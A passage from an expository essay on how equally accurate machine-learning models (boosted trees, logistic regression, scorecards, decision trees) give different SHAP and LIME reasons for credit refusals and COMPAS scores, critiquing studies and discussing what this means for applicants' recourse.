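Using only the four inputs that appear in both lists gives 0.6. Either way, the paper's main example of an unreliable explanation is on the reliable side of the paper's own threshold, at least for this pair of models. The defendant would still notice that the main reason changes from prior convictions to age, and that sex replaces the charge degree in third place.

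It is also unclear whom the numbers describe, because the same 38 and 42 percent appear in the paper both as the result for high-risk defendants in general and as the weights for this one person. The case usefully illustrates how reasons can change, but it can't show how often they do.

### Does the model type cause the gap?

Thackshanaramana ran a second experiment to rule out chance in training. On 20 data sets with fixed training and test records, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds always had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana presents this as the paper's central result and concludes that the model type, rather than training variance, accounts for the whole gap.

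However, a new seed may not produce a new XGBoost model. Bensmail (2026) points out in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that boosted trees are deterministic unless the program trains them on random samples of the rows and columns. By default, XGBoost uses all the rows and columns. If the second experiment kept the default settings, as the main one did, it compared each XGBoost model with an identical copy, so the correlation should be 1.000 in every case. The same problem applies to the experiment's comparison of logistic regression with itself. With a fixed penalty on large weights, logistic regression has only one best solution for a given set of records, whatever the seed.

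So the control is close to empty, and the gap of 0.631 that results from it shouldn't be used. The main experiment has a better baseline. There, too, the models being compared had to share their training records, since all five explained the same test cases, and pairs of different tree-based models reached 0.676 rather than 1. This leaves a gap of 0.261. (Even that number is a little uncertain. Every pair of models contributes equally many comparisons, yet the six averages that the paper gives for pairs of tree-based models have a mean of 0.660.)

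A more serious problem is that Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models but KernelSHAP for logistic regression. KernelSHAP estimates any model's SHAP values from a sample of input combinations, in this case 1,000. Only the comparisons between a tree-based and a linear model mixed the two estimators, so any systematic difference between the estimators contributes to the gap. There could well be such a difference if the study used the path-dependent variant of TreeSHAP, but the paper doesn't specify the variant.

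The study checked for random noise by running KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same model. The variance between runs was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. That rules out sampling noise as the main cause of the disagreement on average, but repeating one estimator can't detect a systematic difference between estimators. The noise may also be worse where there are many inputs. KernelSHAP estimates one number per input, and 1,000 samples is not a lot for the data set with 856 inputs, which is also where the paper reports the most disagreement, with 61.4 percent of correlations below 0.5. Thackshanaramana could have used the exact formula for linear models instead.

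A test with LIME, which works the same way for trees and linear models, gives some idea of how much the explanation method matters. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. On five data sets, including COMPAS and one of the credit sets, the average correlation was 0.658 between tree-based models and 0.580 between a tree-based and a linear model. That gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the gap with SHAP. It is smaller almost entirely because the mixed pairs correlated more strongly with LIME, as one would expect if the mismatched estimators had widened the gap with SHAP.

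Another explanation, from Thackshanaramana, is that LIME approximates every model with a linear one and so hides some of the real differences. Both explanations could be true. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the SHAP figure is for all 24 data sets and the LIME figure is for five. Running interventional SHAP on all the models, with one background population, would separate the two explanations. Until then, the 0.261 is best read as the combined effect of the model type and the estimator.

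### Were the models equally good?

Logistic regression had an average accuracy of 0.792, and the tree-based models had between 0.818 and 0.827. Thackshanaramana places all of them in the Rashomon set, but including them all requires a margin of at least 3.5 percentage points. Under the one-percent margin that Marx and colleagues used for COMPAS, logistic regression would on average be outside the set. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because the linear model missed patterns that the trees found. A lender that noticed a three-point difference would have a reason to prefer the trees as more accurate. The accuracies that the paper lists for the individual data sets average 0.90, which is hard to reconcile with an average of at most 0.827 for any one model.

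The models' predictions also agreed less than the paper's language suggests. On average, at least two of the five models disagreed on almost a third of the test cases, and the experiment left those cases out. In the cases it kept, the models' scores could still differ widely, so their attributions could add up to different totals.

For a refused applicant, it is right to compare the reasons from models that agree on the decision. That comparison isn't enough to show that the model type causes the gap in reasons. It would help to know whether the gap shrinks among cases where the models' scores nearly match, but the paper doesn't report this.

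Results also vary widely between data sets. Only 12.3 percent of the correlations were below 0.5 for a set of banknote measurements with four inputs, about a fifth of the rate for the 856-input set. In the paper's statistical model, the variance between data sets (0.074) is larger than the remaining variance within them (0.045). A lender would probably learn more about how far its candidate models would disagree from its own loan records than from the 35.4 percent average.

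### Credit models that differ only in their seed

Brunet and colleagues had already measured how retraining alone affects explanations, on data closer to a lender's. They used two credit data sets and one of car insurance claims. On each, they trained 1,224 models and kept the best 3 percent, or 36 models. The models were of three types: logistic regressions, ordinary neural networks and deeper networks designed for tables. They also trained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the random seed. Then they explained the predictions for 1,000 people, using one SHAP-type estimator and the same samples for every model, which avoids mismatched estimators.

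The table gives the chance that a person's top three inputs differ between two models. Brunet and colleagues also counted it as a difference if the same input raised the person's risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

| Data set | Same configuration, new seed | Two of the 36 best models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43.4% | 76.6% |

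These figures use a sample of past applicants as the background. When Brunet and colleagues compared each person with the average applicant instead, all six figures were higher, at 48 to 72 percent for new seeds and 67 to 84 percent for the best models.

Changing only the seed therefore changed the top three in between a third and a half of comparisons. Switching among the best models added 24 to 33 percentage points. Contradictions, in which a top-three input counts against the person in one model and in their favour in the other, were rare with new seeds (at most 2.4 percent) but reached 36.5 percent among the best models for UCI Credit Card. The whole increase cannot be attributed to the model type, because the 36 best models could also differ in their settings and in which records they trained on.

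Brunet and colleagues didn't limit the comparison to people who got the same decision from both models, but this makes little difference. When the threshold accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed about the decision for at most 12.7 percent of people. Even if the reasons differed in every one of those cases, on Give Me Some Credit, which had the lowest rate of differing reasons, they would still differ in (59.9 − 12.7) / (100 − 12.7), or 54 percent, of the cases with matching decisions.

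*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* suggests where the effect of the seed comes from in neural networks. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks while varying one random element at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training records, or the parts of the network switched off at random during training. They compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced the overlap in the most important inputs the most, and varying everything at once had about the same effect. The differences were smaller for images. The tables contained spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, and the researchers used four attribution methods other than SHAP, so the result supports the general pattern but doesn't show how often reasons would change in credit models.

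### One setting in a linear model

Logistic regression has only one best solution for a given penalty on large weights, but the developer has to set that penalty, and changing it can change the reasons. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients. The average accuracy of models with strong and weak penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but their most important genes were different. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised models. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and in 87 for weakly penalised models.

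These differences follow the setting and are reproducible, so they aren't noise in the usual sense. They also occur within one fairly narrow model type. When Bensmail retrained boosted trees with random sampling switched on, the explanations mostly stayed the same, which suggests that some model types are much less sensitive to the seed than neural networks are. A credit file has far fewer inputs than a genetic data set, and they are less interchangeable, so one shouldn't expect effects this large in lending. Bensmail also averaged the attributions over 200 patients at a time, and individual explanations could behave differently.

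### More data, and simpler data

Both credit data sets in the 2026 study are much smaller than the one used to build the Federal Reserve's scoring model. This matters because part of the disagreement between models goes away with more data. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained the three best models for each of five data sets on increasing numbers of records. With fewer than 128 records, the SHAP explanations varied widely. On three of the data sets, including COMPAS, the models moved steadily towards a common ranking as records were added.

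The results on two data sets limit what a lender can conclude from this. On the German credit data, the same 1,000 applications that Thackshanaramana used, the three models hardly predicted better than chance, so they had learned little that their explanations could agree on. On COMPAS, the three best models were all boosting methods, which are usually built from trees. Poiret and colleagues therefore show that the explanations of similar models converge on that data set, as the theory predicts, but leave open whether those of trees and linear models would.

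In simulated data, where researchers control the true relation, models of different types often agree fairly well. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, generated 81 data sets of 5,000 records each, varying the number of inputs, the correlation between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. They kept the ten best models for each data set, whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points, and ranked the inputs by their average SHAP value over the whole data set. On average, the gap between an input's highest and lowest rank was about 10 percent of the number of inputs, or two places out of 20. Some inputs' ranks varied much more. In one data set, one input ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

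Wang and colleagues also found that correlation between inputs had the largest effect on how far SHAP's ranking departed from the true one, while interactions and curved effects had smaller effects. Why two models disagree is a somewhat different question, but this finding suggests that the theorem in the 2026 paper, which relies entirely on interactions, leaves out the more important cause. The close agreement among the five models in Li's simulation, where the inputs were independent, is consistent with this.

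### How large is the effect?

It is well established that models of similar accuracy often make the same decision about a person but differ in their main reasons. Brunet and colleagues found this in credit data using a consistent estimator, and the finding holds after correcting for differing decisions. There is also good evidence that trees and linear models agree with each other less than trees agree with other trees. This pattern holds for nearly all of the 24 data sets and for six linear models, and it is weaker but still present with LIME.

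The size of that second effect varies across Thackshanaramana's experiments. The gap in average correlation is 0.63 with the faulty control, 0.26 in the main comparison, 0.19 in the experiment with neural networks and 0.08 with LIME. Even without the faulty control, the largest gap is about three times the smallest. For neural networks, changing the model type seems to add little disagreement beyond what a new seed already causes. The claim that model type is the main driver of disagreement is therefore too strong, though it is probably one of the drivers.

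None of these studies measured how often the reasons in a refusal letter would change. They included people who got the favourable decision, and their top-three lists could contain inputs that worked in the person's favour, which a lender wouldn't give as reasons for a refusal. Excluding those people and inputs could raise or lower the rate of change. To find out, a lender would have to run its candidate models on its own refused applicants and compare the resulting letters.

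## Does choosing an interpretable model settle what the reasons are?

Most of the disagreement described so far involves black-box models and the methods used to explain them, but reasons can also differ when a lender uses a model its staff can read. Using a readable model removes the risk that a post-hoc explanation will misdescribe it. However, many readable models may fit the same loan records about equally well and give an applicant different reasons. Even with a single scorecard, the main reason for a refusal depends on what someone chooses to compare the applicant's points with.

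### The case for readable models

Rudin's central argument is that an interpretable model provides its own explanation. The reason given to the applicant is part of the calculation that produced the decision, so it cannot misrepresent that calculation. A second model built to imitate a black box can give wrong explanations. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

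People can also check a readable model for mistakes. Rudin estimates that if staff mistype one percent of the many factors in COMPAS, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73 percent.) By contrast, a scoring system that Rudin reproduces has only five lines. It adds points for prior arrests and for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one at age 40 or over. A total of 1 means a 50 percent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1 percent, so a defendant wrongly given an extra point can see how much the mistake raised the predicted risk.

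A readable model also lets people see what it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin argues that an accurate interpretable model usually exists, because when the data allow many good models, some of them are probably simple. (How much accuracy is lost by choosing a simple model is a separate question.) In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box for credit risk and then explain it. An interpretable model won one of the prizes, and the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable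 alternatives are.

The objection to imitation models doesn't fully apply to SHAP, which works from the black box's own outputs. But a SHAP list is still a summary, so an applicant can't use it to recalculate the score or see how the inputs combine, as they could with a scorecard.

### Race and age in COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS involved a model that nobody outside the company could read. In 2016, ProPublica reporters studied the scores of defendants in Broward County. They didn't have the formula, so they fitted a regression that used race, age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later reoffending to predict who got a higher score. They reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants who were similar on the other factors.

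Rudin objects that this regression is a second model, and that its use of race doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that the finding depended on how the regression modeled age. COMPAS scores appear to follow a curve as age rises, but in their view ProPublica had assumed a simpler relation. Because age is correlated with race in these data, race could appear to explain the part of the age effect that the regression missed.

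A small invented example shows how. Suppose a score depends only on age, with 9 points at age 19 and 5 points at age 24, and that all the young defendants are one age or the other. In one racial group 80 percent of them are 19, and in the other 20 percent are. The group averages are

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 and 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8.

A regression that records age only as under 25 or not will attribute a 2.4-point gap between the groups to race. If it records exact age, the gap disappears.

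Rudin concludes only that COMPAS might not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. The critics didn't have the formula either, so they couldn't prove it.

ProPublica presented the regression as a test for racial disparities after controlling for other factors, which is a weaker claim than that race is an input. ProPublica's best-known finding did not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated about 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. A score based only on age and criminal history can produce that difference. The argument about age therefore weakens the claim that race is a reason for the scores, but not the finding that the error rates were unequal.

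If the company published the formula, anyone could check whether race is an input and how age counts, which is a strong point in favour of readable models. But publication would not show that an equally accurate model had to use the same inputs. Rudin compares COMPAS with the short rule list described earlier and marks sex as an optional input to the list, so whoever builds the list may be able to decide whether sex is among the reasons.

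### The order of the rules

That rule list also shows that people can read the same model in more than one way. A 19-year-old man with four prior offences fits both its first rule, for men aged 18 to 20, and its last, for anyone with more than three prior offences. Read from the top, the list gives his age and sex as the reason. If the developer had put the last rule first, the reason would be his criminal record. All three rules predict arrest, so their order does not affect any prediction.

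SHAP would give both versions the same attributions because their outputs are identical. The post-hoc method is therefore more consistent here than reading the reason directly from the model as written.

Rudin discusses a similar case in lending. A model refuses a loan if any one of these is true:

- the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past account
- the applicant has at least four bad past accounts
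- the applicant has a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts

Rudin suggests that the lender need show the applicant only one condition that applies, since one is enough to justify the refusal. But an applicant with a short history and five bad accounts meets the first two conditions. The lender can choose which to cite, and an applicant who fixed only that problem could still be refused under the other. Listing every condition that applies would solve this but would make the letter longer.

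*No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models must themselves be explained, and points out that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Rudin agrees that no single definition could suit every field.

### A trillion decision trees

The examples above concern a single model. To find out how many readable models are about equally good, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, developed an algorithm that lists every small decision tree within a chosen margin of the best one. It rates each tree t by its error rate plus a penalty for size:

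Obj(t) = error(t) + λ × (number of leaves),

where a leaf is the end of a branch. It keeps every tree for which Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(best tree).

With only ten yes-or-no inputs and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to check one by one. The algorithm therefore works on unfinished trees and calculates how good each could become if its remaining branches made no mistakes. If even that would fall outside the margin, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

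For the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a margin of 15 percent, the set contains about a trillion trees. This margin is wide. If the best tree's objective were 0.35, the limit would be 0.4025, which would allow about five more mistakes per 100 people. But a tighter margin can still leave many trees to choose from, such as the more than 1,000 counted within one percent of the best.

Retraining a model a few times would reveal almost none of this variety. On Monk2, a standard test problem, the algorithm found about 10⁸ good trees, while a method that samples trees at random found only 488 distinct ones in 46 seconds. A lender that retrains its tree 20 times and keeps getting the same reasons has seen very few of the alternatives.

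A trillion trees give fewer than a trillion different sets of reasons, though, because trees that test the same conditions in a different order count separately. The algorithm also needs yes-or-no inputs, so a number such as the count of prior offences becomes several inputs with different cut-offs. Replacing "more than two" with "more than three" makes a new tree, but a judge would probably hear "prior offences" either way.

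The importance of each input across the whole set of good trees is a better guide to the reasons. Xin and colleagues calculated each input's lowest and highest importance among these trees, using a margin of 5 percent. On the COMPAS data, inputs based on prior offences were very important to some of the trees. On survey data about who would accept a coupon for a bar, two inputs recording how often people went to bars were the most important in every good tree. How much freedom a developer has over the reasons therefore depends on the data.

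These ranges describe importance across a whole data set. The reason for one person's prediction is the path that person takes through the tree. An input whose overall importance is stable could still be on some people's paths in one tree but not in another. A developer with the full list of trees could count, for each refused applicant, the number of trees in which each reason appears.

### Additive models and scorecards

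Credit scorecards belong to a different family, additive models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies additive models that divide each numerical input into ranges and give each range its own weight, which makes them in effect scorecards with unrounded points.

Because the points can change by any amount, there are infinitely many good models and no algorithm can list them. Once the ranges are fixed, however, the good models form a single region without holes or dents. Zhong and colleagues approximate it with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in as many dimensions as there are weights:

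(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1.

Here ω is the list of weights, ω_c is the centre of the region, and Q describes its shape. In directions where the ellipsoid is long, the weights can change a lot while the model stays almost as good. The researchers can draw models at random from the region or search it for the models that rely most and least on a given input.

On a diabetes data set, with a margin of one percent, blood glucose was the most important input in every good model. A doctor who switched between these models would usually find the same input at the top. On data from intensive care patients, Zhong and colleagues examined a sudden dip near 330 in the curve for an input labelled PFratio. Of 10,000 models drawn from the region, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, and some of the others had an upward one. A reading in that range could therefore lower a patient's estimated risk in one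 model and raise it in another. Only about one patient in 8,300 has such a reading, so the direction of the jump barely affects the model's overall performance, and few patients would ever notice it.

Users can also ask for a particular curve. In the diabetes model, the curve for blood pressure has a jump near 60, which a doctor might think implausible. In 0.04 seconds, a program found a good model whose curve falls steadily instead. When the researchers asked to flatten the jump in other ways, no model in the region matched the request exactly, and the closest ones kept a small step. The data therefore limit how much a user can change a curve. Within those limits, a developer who dislikes a reason can sometimes weaken or remove it with almost no loss of accuracy.

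*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from credit. The FICO comparison described earlier also included a two-layer additive model, which the researchers class as interpretable. The table compares it with logistic regression, the other model whose arithmetic a person could follow. The last three columns show how much each model's error rose when the researchers scrambled an input.

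| Model | Ranking score (1 is perfect) | External risk estimate | Recent inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The two models' scores are almost equal, but the input that matters most to logistic regression makes no measurable difference to the additive model. The additive model may still use borrowing levels, because if it draws on several overlapping measures of debt, scrambling one of them might barely lower its score. Still, a lender choosing between these two models could reasonably expect its letters to depend on the choice.

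Readable models can also differ in form. On the same data, Rudin and colleagues show a tree with seven leaves and an additive model with 11 inputs, both about 72 percent accurate. The reasons from the tree are combinations of conditions, while those from the additive model are the points assigned to each input separately.

Similar algorithms exist for scoring systems with whole-number points. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) list trees, additive models and scoring systems among the types whose good models can be enumerated. However, their experiments studied who would get a scarce place in a healthcare programme, not the reasons people would receive. The closest evidence on individual reasons is Thackshanaramana's comparison of six linear models. Their attributions were similar, but this did not rule out a different main reason for the same person.

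Rudin accepts that no model is clearly best when several perform similarly, and regards this as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. Penalising complexity more heavily would make the result more stable but leave the experts less choice. The argument for expecting an accurate, readable model is that many good models exist, which also means that several of them will often be readable.

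### One scorecard, two main reasons

Suppose the lender has settled on one scorecard, and everyone agrees on the points. It refuses an applicant whose points for two inputs are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Input | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average | Points below maximum | Points below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 65 | 40 | 5 |
| Credit use | 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

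Payment history is the main reason for the refusal when measured from the maximum, but credit use is the main reason when measured from the average. Both statements are true of the same model, applicant and decision.

For each input, the two methods differ by a fixed amount, the distance between the average and the maximum, which is 35 points for payment history and 10 for credit use. Measuring from the maximum therefore adds 25 more points to payment history than to credit use, which outweighs this applicant's 15-point difference in the other direction. With this method, an applicant who was exactly average on both inputs would also get payment history as the main reason. In general, measuring from the maximum tends to select inputs on which most people fall well short of a perfect score, while measuring from the average tends to select those on which the applicant is unusual.

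McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe points below maximum as an industry standard for logistic regression and show that the same choice of reference arises in SHAP. If an applicant scores 600 and the reference is the average score of 675, the SHAP values add up to −75, and some of them may be positive. If the reference is a perfect applicant with 850 points, the values add up to −250, and in a suitably built model none of them is positive. For a scorecard, these two versions of SHAP give the last two columns of the table with the signs reversed.

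Each method is reasonable. Comparing an applicant's points with the maximum shows where they lost the most, and comparing with the average shows how they differ from other people. If the letter names only "credit use", the applicant can't tell which comparison the lender made. US credit rules don't prescribe a single method, so the lender or its supplier has to choose.

### What two sellers say

Companies that sell credit models disagree about which kind gives proper reasons for a refusal. McBurnett and coauthors work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a neural network called NeuroDecision. The network is too complex for a person to read in full, but Equifax constrains it so that each input can affect the score in only one direction. More debt past due, for instance, can never raise an applicant's score. Equifax argues that such constraints make a model explainable, and that the choice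 of explanation method matters less.

In its first test, Equifax trained NeuroDecision and a logistic regression on the same 30 inputs and compared the top four reasons for each consumer. These are the lists for one of them:

| Rank | NeuroDecision | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Number of collections | Bankcard utilization |
| 2 | Too little information on mortgage accounts | Number of collections |
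| 3 | Age of bankcard accounts | Age of bankcard accounts |
| 4 | Percentage of accounts with credit unions | Age of revolving account activity |

The reasons or their order differed for 95 percent of consumers. The logistic regression was also a poor model, because one input had a coefficient with the wrong sign and two were not statistically significant.

McBurnett and colleagues conclude that a lender using NeuroDecision must not take its reasons from the logistic regression. They are right, because those reasons would explain a different model's score. But if the lender used the logistic regression instead, NeuroDecision's reasons would be the misleading ones. The test therefore can't show which model's reasons are better.

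The evidence for the constraint is more persuasive. When Equifax trained a second network without the constraint on subprime car loans, a larger amount past due raised the score. Equifax attributes this to correlation between the inputs. It also compared NeuroDecision with XGBoost on personal loans in Europe, and the two were almost equally accurate, with scores of 0.421 and 0.424 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But XGBoost counted one applicant's high loan payment relative to income in their favour. Advice based on that model could encourage people to take on more debt than they can afford.

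Equifax chose these examples and has a product to sell, but the constraint does prevent a model from rewarding behaviour that the lender knows to be risky. The constraint has no effect on how large each contribution is. The two scorecards discussed earlier both satisfy it, yet they refuse the same people for different main reasons.

Zest AI sells lenders more complex models and explains them with methods based on Shapley values. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) argues that interpretable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes, and that they still need post-hoc explanation. Lenders already use computers to work out why simple models refuse applicants, and these models may have a few dozen inputs. A large weight also reveals little by itself, because an input that hardly varies between applicants accounts for little of the difference between their scores.

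The scorecard example supports part of this argument. After adding up the points, someone still has to rank the reasons, and the ranking depends on a reference point that isn't in the scorecard. But an applicant who knows the reference point can check the ranking by subtraction, which nobody can do by hand for a model made of hundreds of trees.

Zest AI also reports testing its own reasons. For each reason given to a refused applicant, it replaced the related inputs with values from approved borrowers and ran the model again. When the reason was recent delinquencies, the applicant's score improved by 28 percent on average and the reason fell 13 places in the ranking. The pattern was the same for all eight reasons in the published results, with score improvements of 15 to 53 percent.

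This is some evidence that the model uses the inputs cited as reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the company had run the same test on inputs it did not cite, since giving a refused applicant an approved borrower's values will often improve the score whichever inputs change. The test also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the letter would have cited recent delinquencies if the company had used another, equally accurate model.

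## Is selecting a model really a choice of reasons, and is any one set of reasons right?

Thackshanaramana draws a broad conclusion from the disagreement between models: "model selection is an explanation choice". On this view, a lender that picks boosted trees because they are slightly more accurate than a scorecard also picks the reasons it will give to the people it refuses. Written out, the argument has four premises:

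1. Several models are accurate enough for the lender's purpose.
2. These models would cite different reasons for the same decision about a person.
3. It matters to the person which reasons the lender cites.
4. Whoever selected the model could have known that the reasons would differ.

Therefore, selecting a model is also selecting reasons.

### Do the premises hold?

Whether several models are "accurate enough" depends on how much accuracy the lender is willing to give up. A lender that prefers the trees because they are more accurate isn't choosing between equally accurate models, but its choice still determines which reasons people are given.

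When the models are equally good, the lender faces what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where incompatible theories fit the evidence equally well. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) count two models as rivals if both perform well enough and the same selection process could have produced either one, for instance with a different random seed. They argue that this is a better test of underdetermination than similar accuracy. Such models fit both the loan records and the developer's knowledge of lending, so the evidence gives no reason to prefer either one.

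More evidence might break the tie, depending on what caused it. Parikh separates ties caused by too few or too noisy records, which more data would resolve, from ties caused by facts nobody recorded, which more data of the same kind would not resolve. Other ties come from the developer's own choices and the limits of training algorithms.

The second premise is well supported in general, but it also has to be true of the particular person. If the main reason for refusing someone is the same under every good model, the lender's choice of model doesn't affect that reason. The reasons also depend on more than the model, since a lender can change them by measuring from a different reference point.

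Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, note that developers usually train several models while they look for good settings. With little extra work, whoever selects the model could compare the reasons each model produces for a sample of refused applicants. A lender that buys one finished model can't make this comparison itself, but it can ask the seller whether anyone has.

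### One refusal, two pieces of advice

The third premise is easiest to test on Ben, whom both the scorecard and the boosted trees refuse under the lender's 20 percent risk threshold. Suppose he owes $12,000 and his oldest account is two years old. (The numbers and formulas are invented.) The scorecard computes

risk in percent = 14 + debt in thousands of dollars − years of credit history = 14 + 12 − 2 = 24.

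For applicants like Ben, the trees amount to a simple rule. Anyone with less than three years of history gets 41 percent. Everyone else gets 15 percent if they owe less than $15,000, and 30 percent if they owe more.

If the average applicant owes $6,000 and has five years of history, SHAP assigns 6 points to Ben's debts and 3 to his short history under the scorecard, so the letter would list his debts first. Under the trees, the letter would cite his short history. Each letter suggests a different form of recourse, meaning something Ben could change to get a different decision.

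| What Ben does | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24%, refused | 41%, refused |
| Pays off $5,000 now | 19%, approved | 41%, refused |
| Waits one year | 23%, refused | 15%, approved |
| Waits one year and pays off $4,000 | 19%, approved | 15%, approved |

If the lender uses the scorecard, Ben might spend $5,000 of his savings to qualify. That works only if the lender is still using the scorecard when he reapplies. If it has switched to the trees, or if he goes to another lender that uses them, he will have spent the money and still be refused. (If it takes him a year to save the $5,000, the advice works under the trees too, but only because his account is a year older.)

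The reasons also affect which mistakes Ben is likely to notice. Suppose he owes $6,000 but the credit bureau has recorded the wrong amount. A letter about his debts gives him a reason to check the record, and correcting it would lower his risk under the scorecard to 18 percent. If the letter is about his short history instead, it would not prompt him to check, and the error could also hurt his application to the next lender.

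Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how often one change can get an applicant approved by many models. One test used 24 linear models of the German credit data and applicants whom at least half of the models rejected. Each applicant's changes were limited to the equivalent of moving one input by two standard deviations. For each model taken separately, a change within this limit led to approval in 92.5 percent of cases on average. All 24 models could be made to approve 64.4 percent of applicants if the change could differ from model to model, and 57.2 percent if the same change had to work for every model.

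Direct conflict between models therefore accounts for only 7.2 points of the 35-point drop. The rest comes from applicants for whom at least one model was impossible to satisfy with a budget of 2. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's algorithm found a change that satisfied every model for 99.7 percent of applicants. Similarly, Ben can satisfy both models if he has enough time and money. Jabbari also trained the models on different subsets of the inputs to make them more varied, so a lender's own candidate models might conflict less.

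Another of Jabbari's tests is closer to the position of someone who follows advice based on one model. It used five small decision trees trained on the COMPAS data. With a budget of 2, the smallest change that worked for one tree worked for all five in 43.0 percent of cases. A change designed to work for all five did so in 62.5 percent of cases.

A lender could give only advice that is likely to survive a change of model, but such advice tends to push people towards the profiles of those who already get favourable outcomes, who usually belong to the majority. Ganesh and colleagues found this in experiments on 39 data sets, where advice that survived more often also tended to go with a larger gap between demographic groups in the burden of refusals and required changes.

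They suggest that the lender should carry some of the burden by choosing a replacement model that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen good model would approve Ben with probability p after he follows the advice, the probability that at least one of k such models would approve him is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and ten models, this is 99.9 percent. The formula covers one person, but the lender has to choose one model for everyone it has advised, and there may be no model that keeps everyone's advice valid. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 candidates still kept more of the advice valid, especially where about half of it would have stayed valid anyway. Whoever selects the next model therefore has some control over whether Ben's effort succeeds.

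### "Only the model in use made the decision"

If the lender used the scorecard, the trees had no part in refusing Ben. One could therefore object that his debts are the reason he was refused, and that any reason the trees would have produced is irrelevant. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, considers a similar doubt about whether people need to hear about models that the developer rejected.

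The objection is right about which reasons are true of the refusal, which is why a lender must not take its reasons from a different model. But it doesn't show that the reasons didn't depend on which model the lender selected. Suppose a bank has two loan officers with equally good records, one of whom looks mainly at debts and the other at credit history. The manager gives Ben's file to the first officer, who refuses him because of his debts. Only that officer's reasons are true of the refusal, but the manager determined which reasons Ben got by assigning the file to that officer, and nothing in the file required the manager to do so. In the same way, the loan records didn't require the lender to use the scorecard.

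Hancox-Li thinks how much a lender should disclose depends on the audience. An experienced data scientist knows that developers discard many good models and will read an explanation with that in mind. An applicant is likely to take one reason as the only explanation, and Hancox-Li calls giving it without mentioning the alternatives "a form of miseducation". This criticism seems too harsh for a letter presented only as a report of what the lender's model relied on, but it is fairer when the letter gives the impression that any sound assessment would have reached the same reason.

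### Two views of one pattern

Perhaps the models' reasons don't conflict. Ben's debts and his short history could both be signs of the same thing, such as having little money to spare, and each model uses a different sign. Hancox-Li finds something like this plausible, at least where inputs interact in complicated ways and can stand in for each other.

Thackshanaramana rejects the idea that models' differing attributions are complementary views. The argument uses a reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between the attributions of every pair of models for one person. Thackshanaramana computed the score from four models and then checked whether a fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2 percent of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1 percent of cases with a score below 0.5. Thackshanaramana argues that if the attributions were complementary views,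 disagreement would not be concentrated in some cases.

But complementary views need not differ equally for everyone. Suppose again that a short history and few accounts always go together. Two models each give 5 points for a missed payment, but one gives 4 points for a short history and the other gives 4 for having few accounts. The lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more. People whose only problem is a missed payment get the same reason under both models, while people whose only problem is a thin credit file get "short history" under one and "few accounts" under the other. The reasons differ only for people with thin files, even though both models describe the same pattern.

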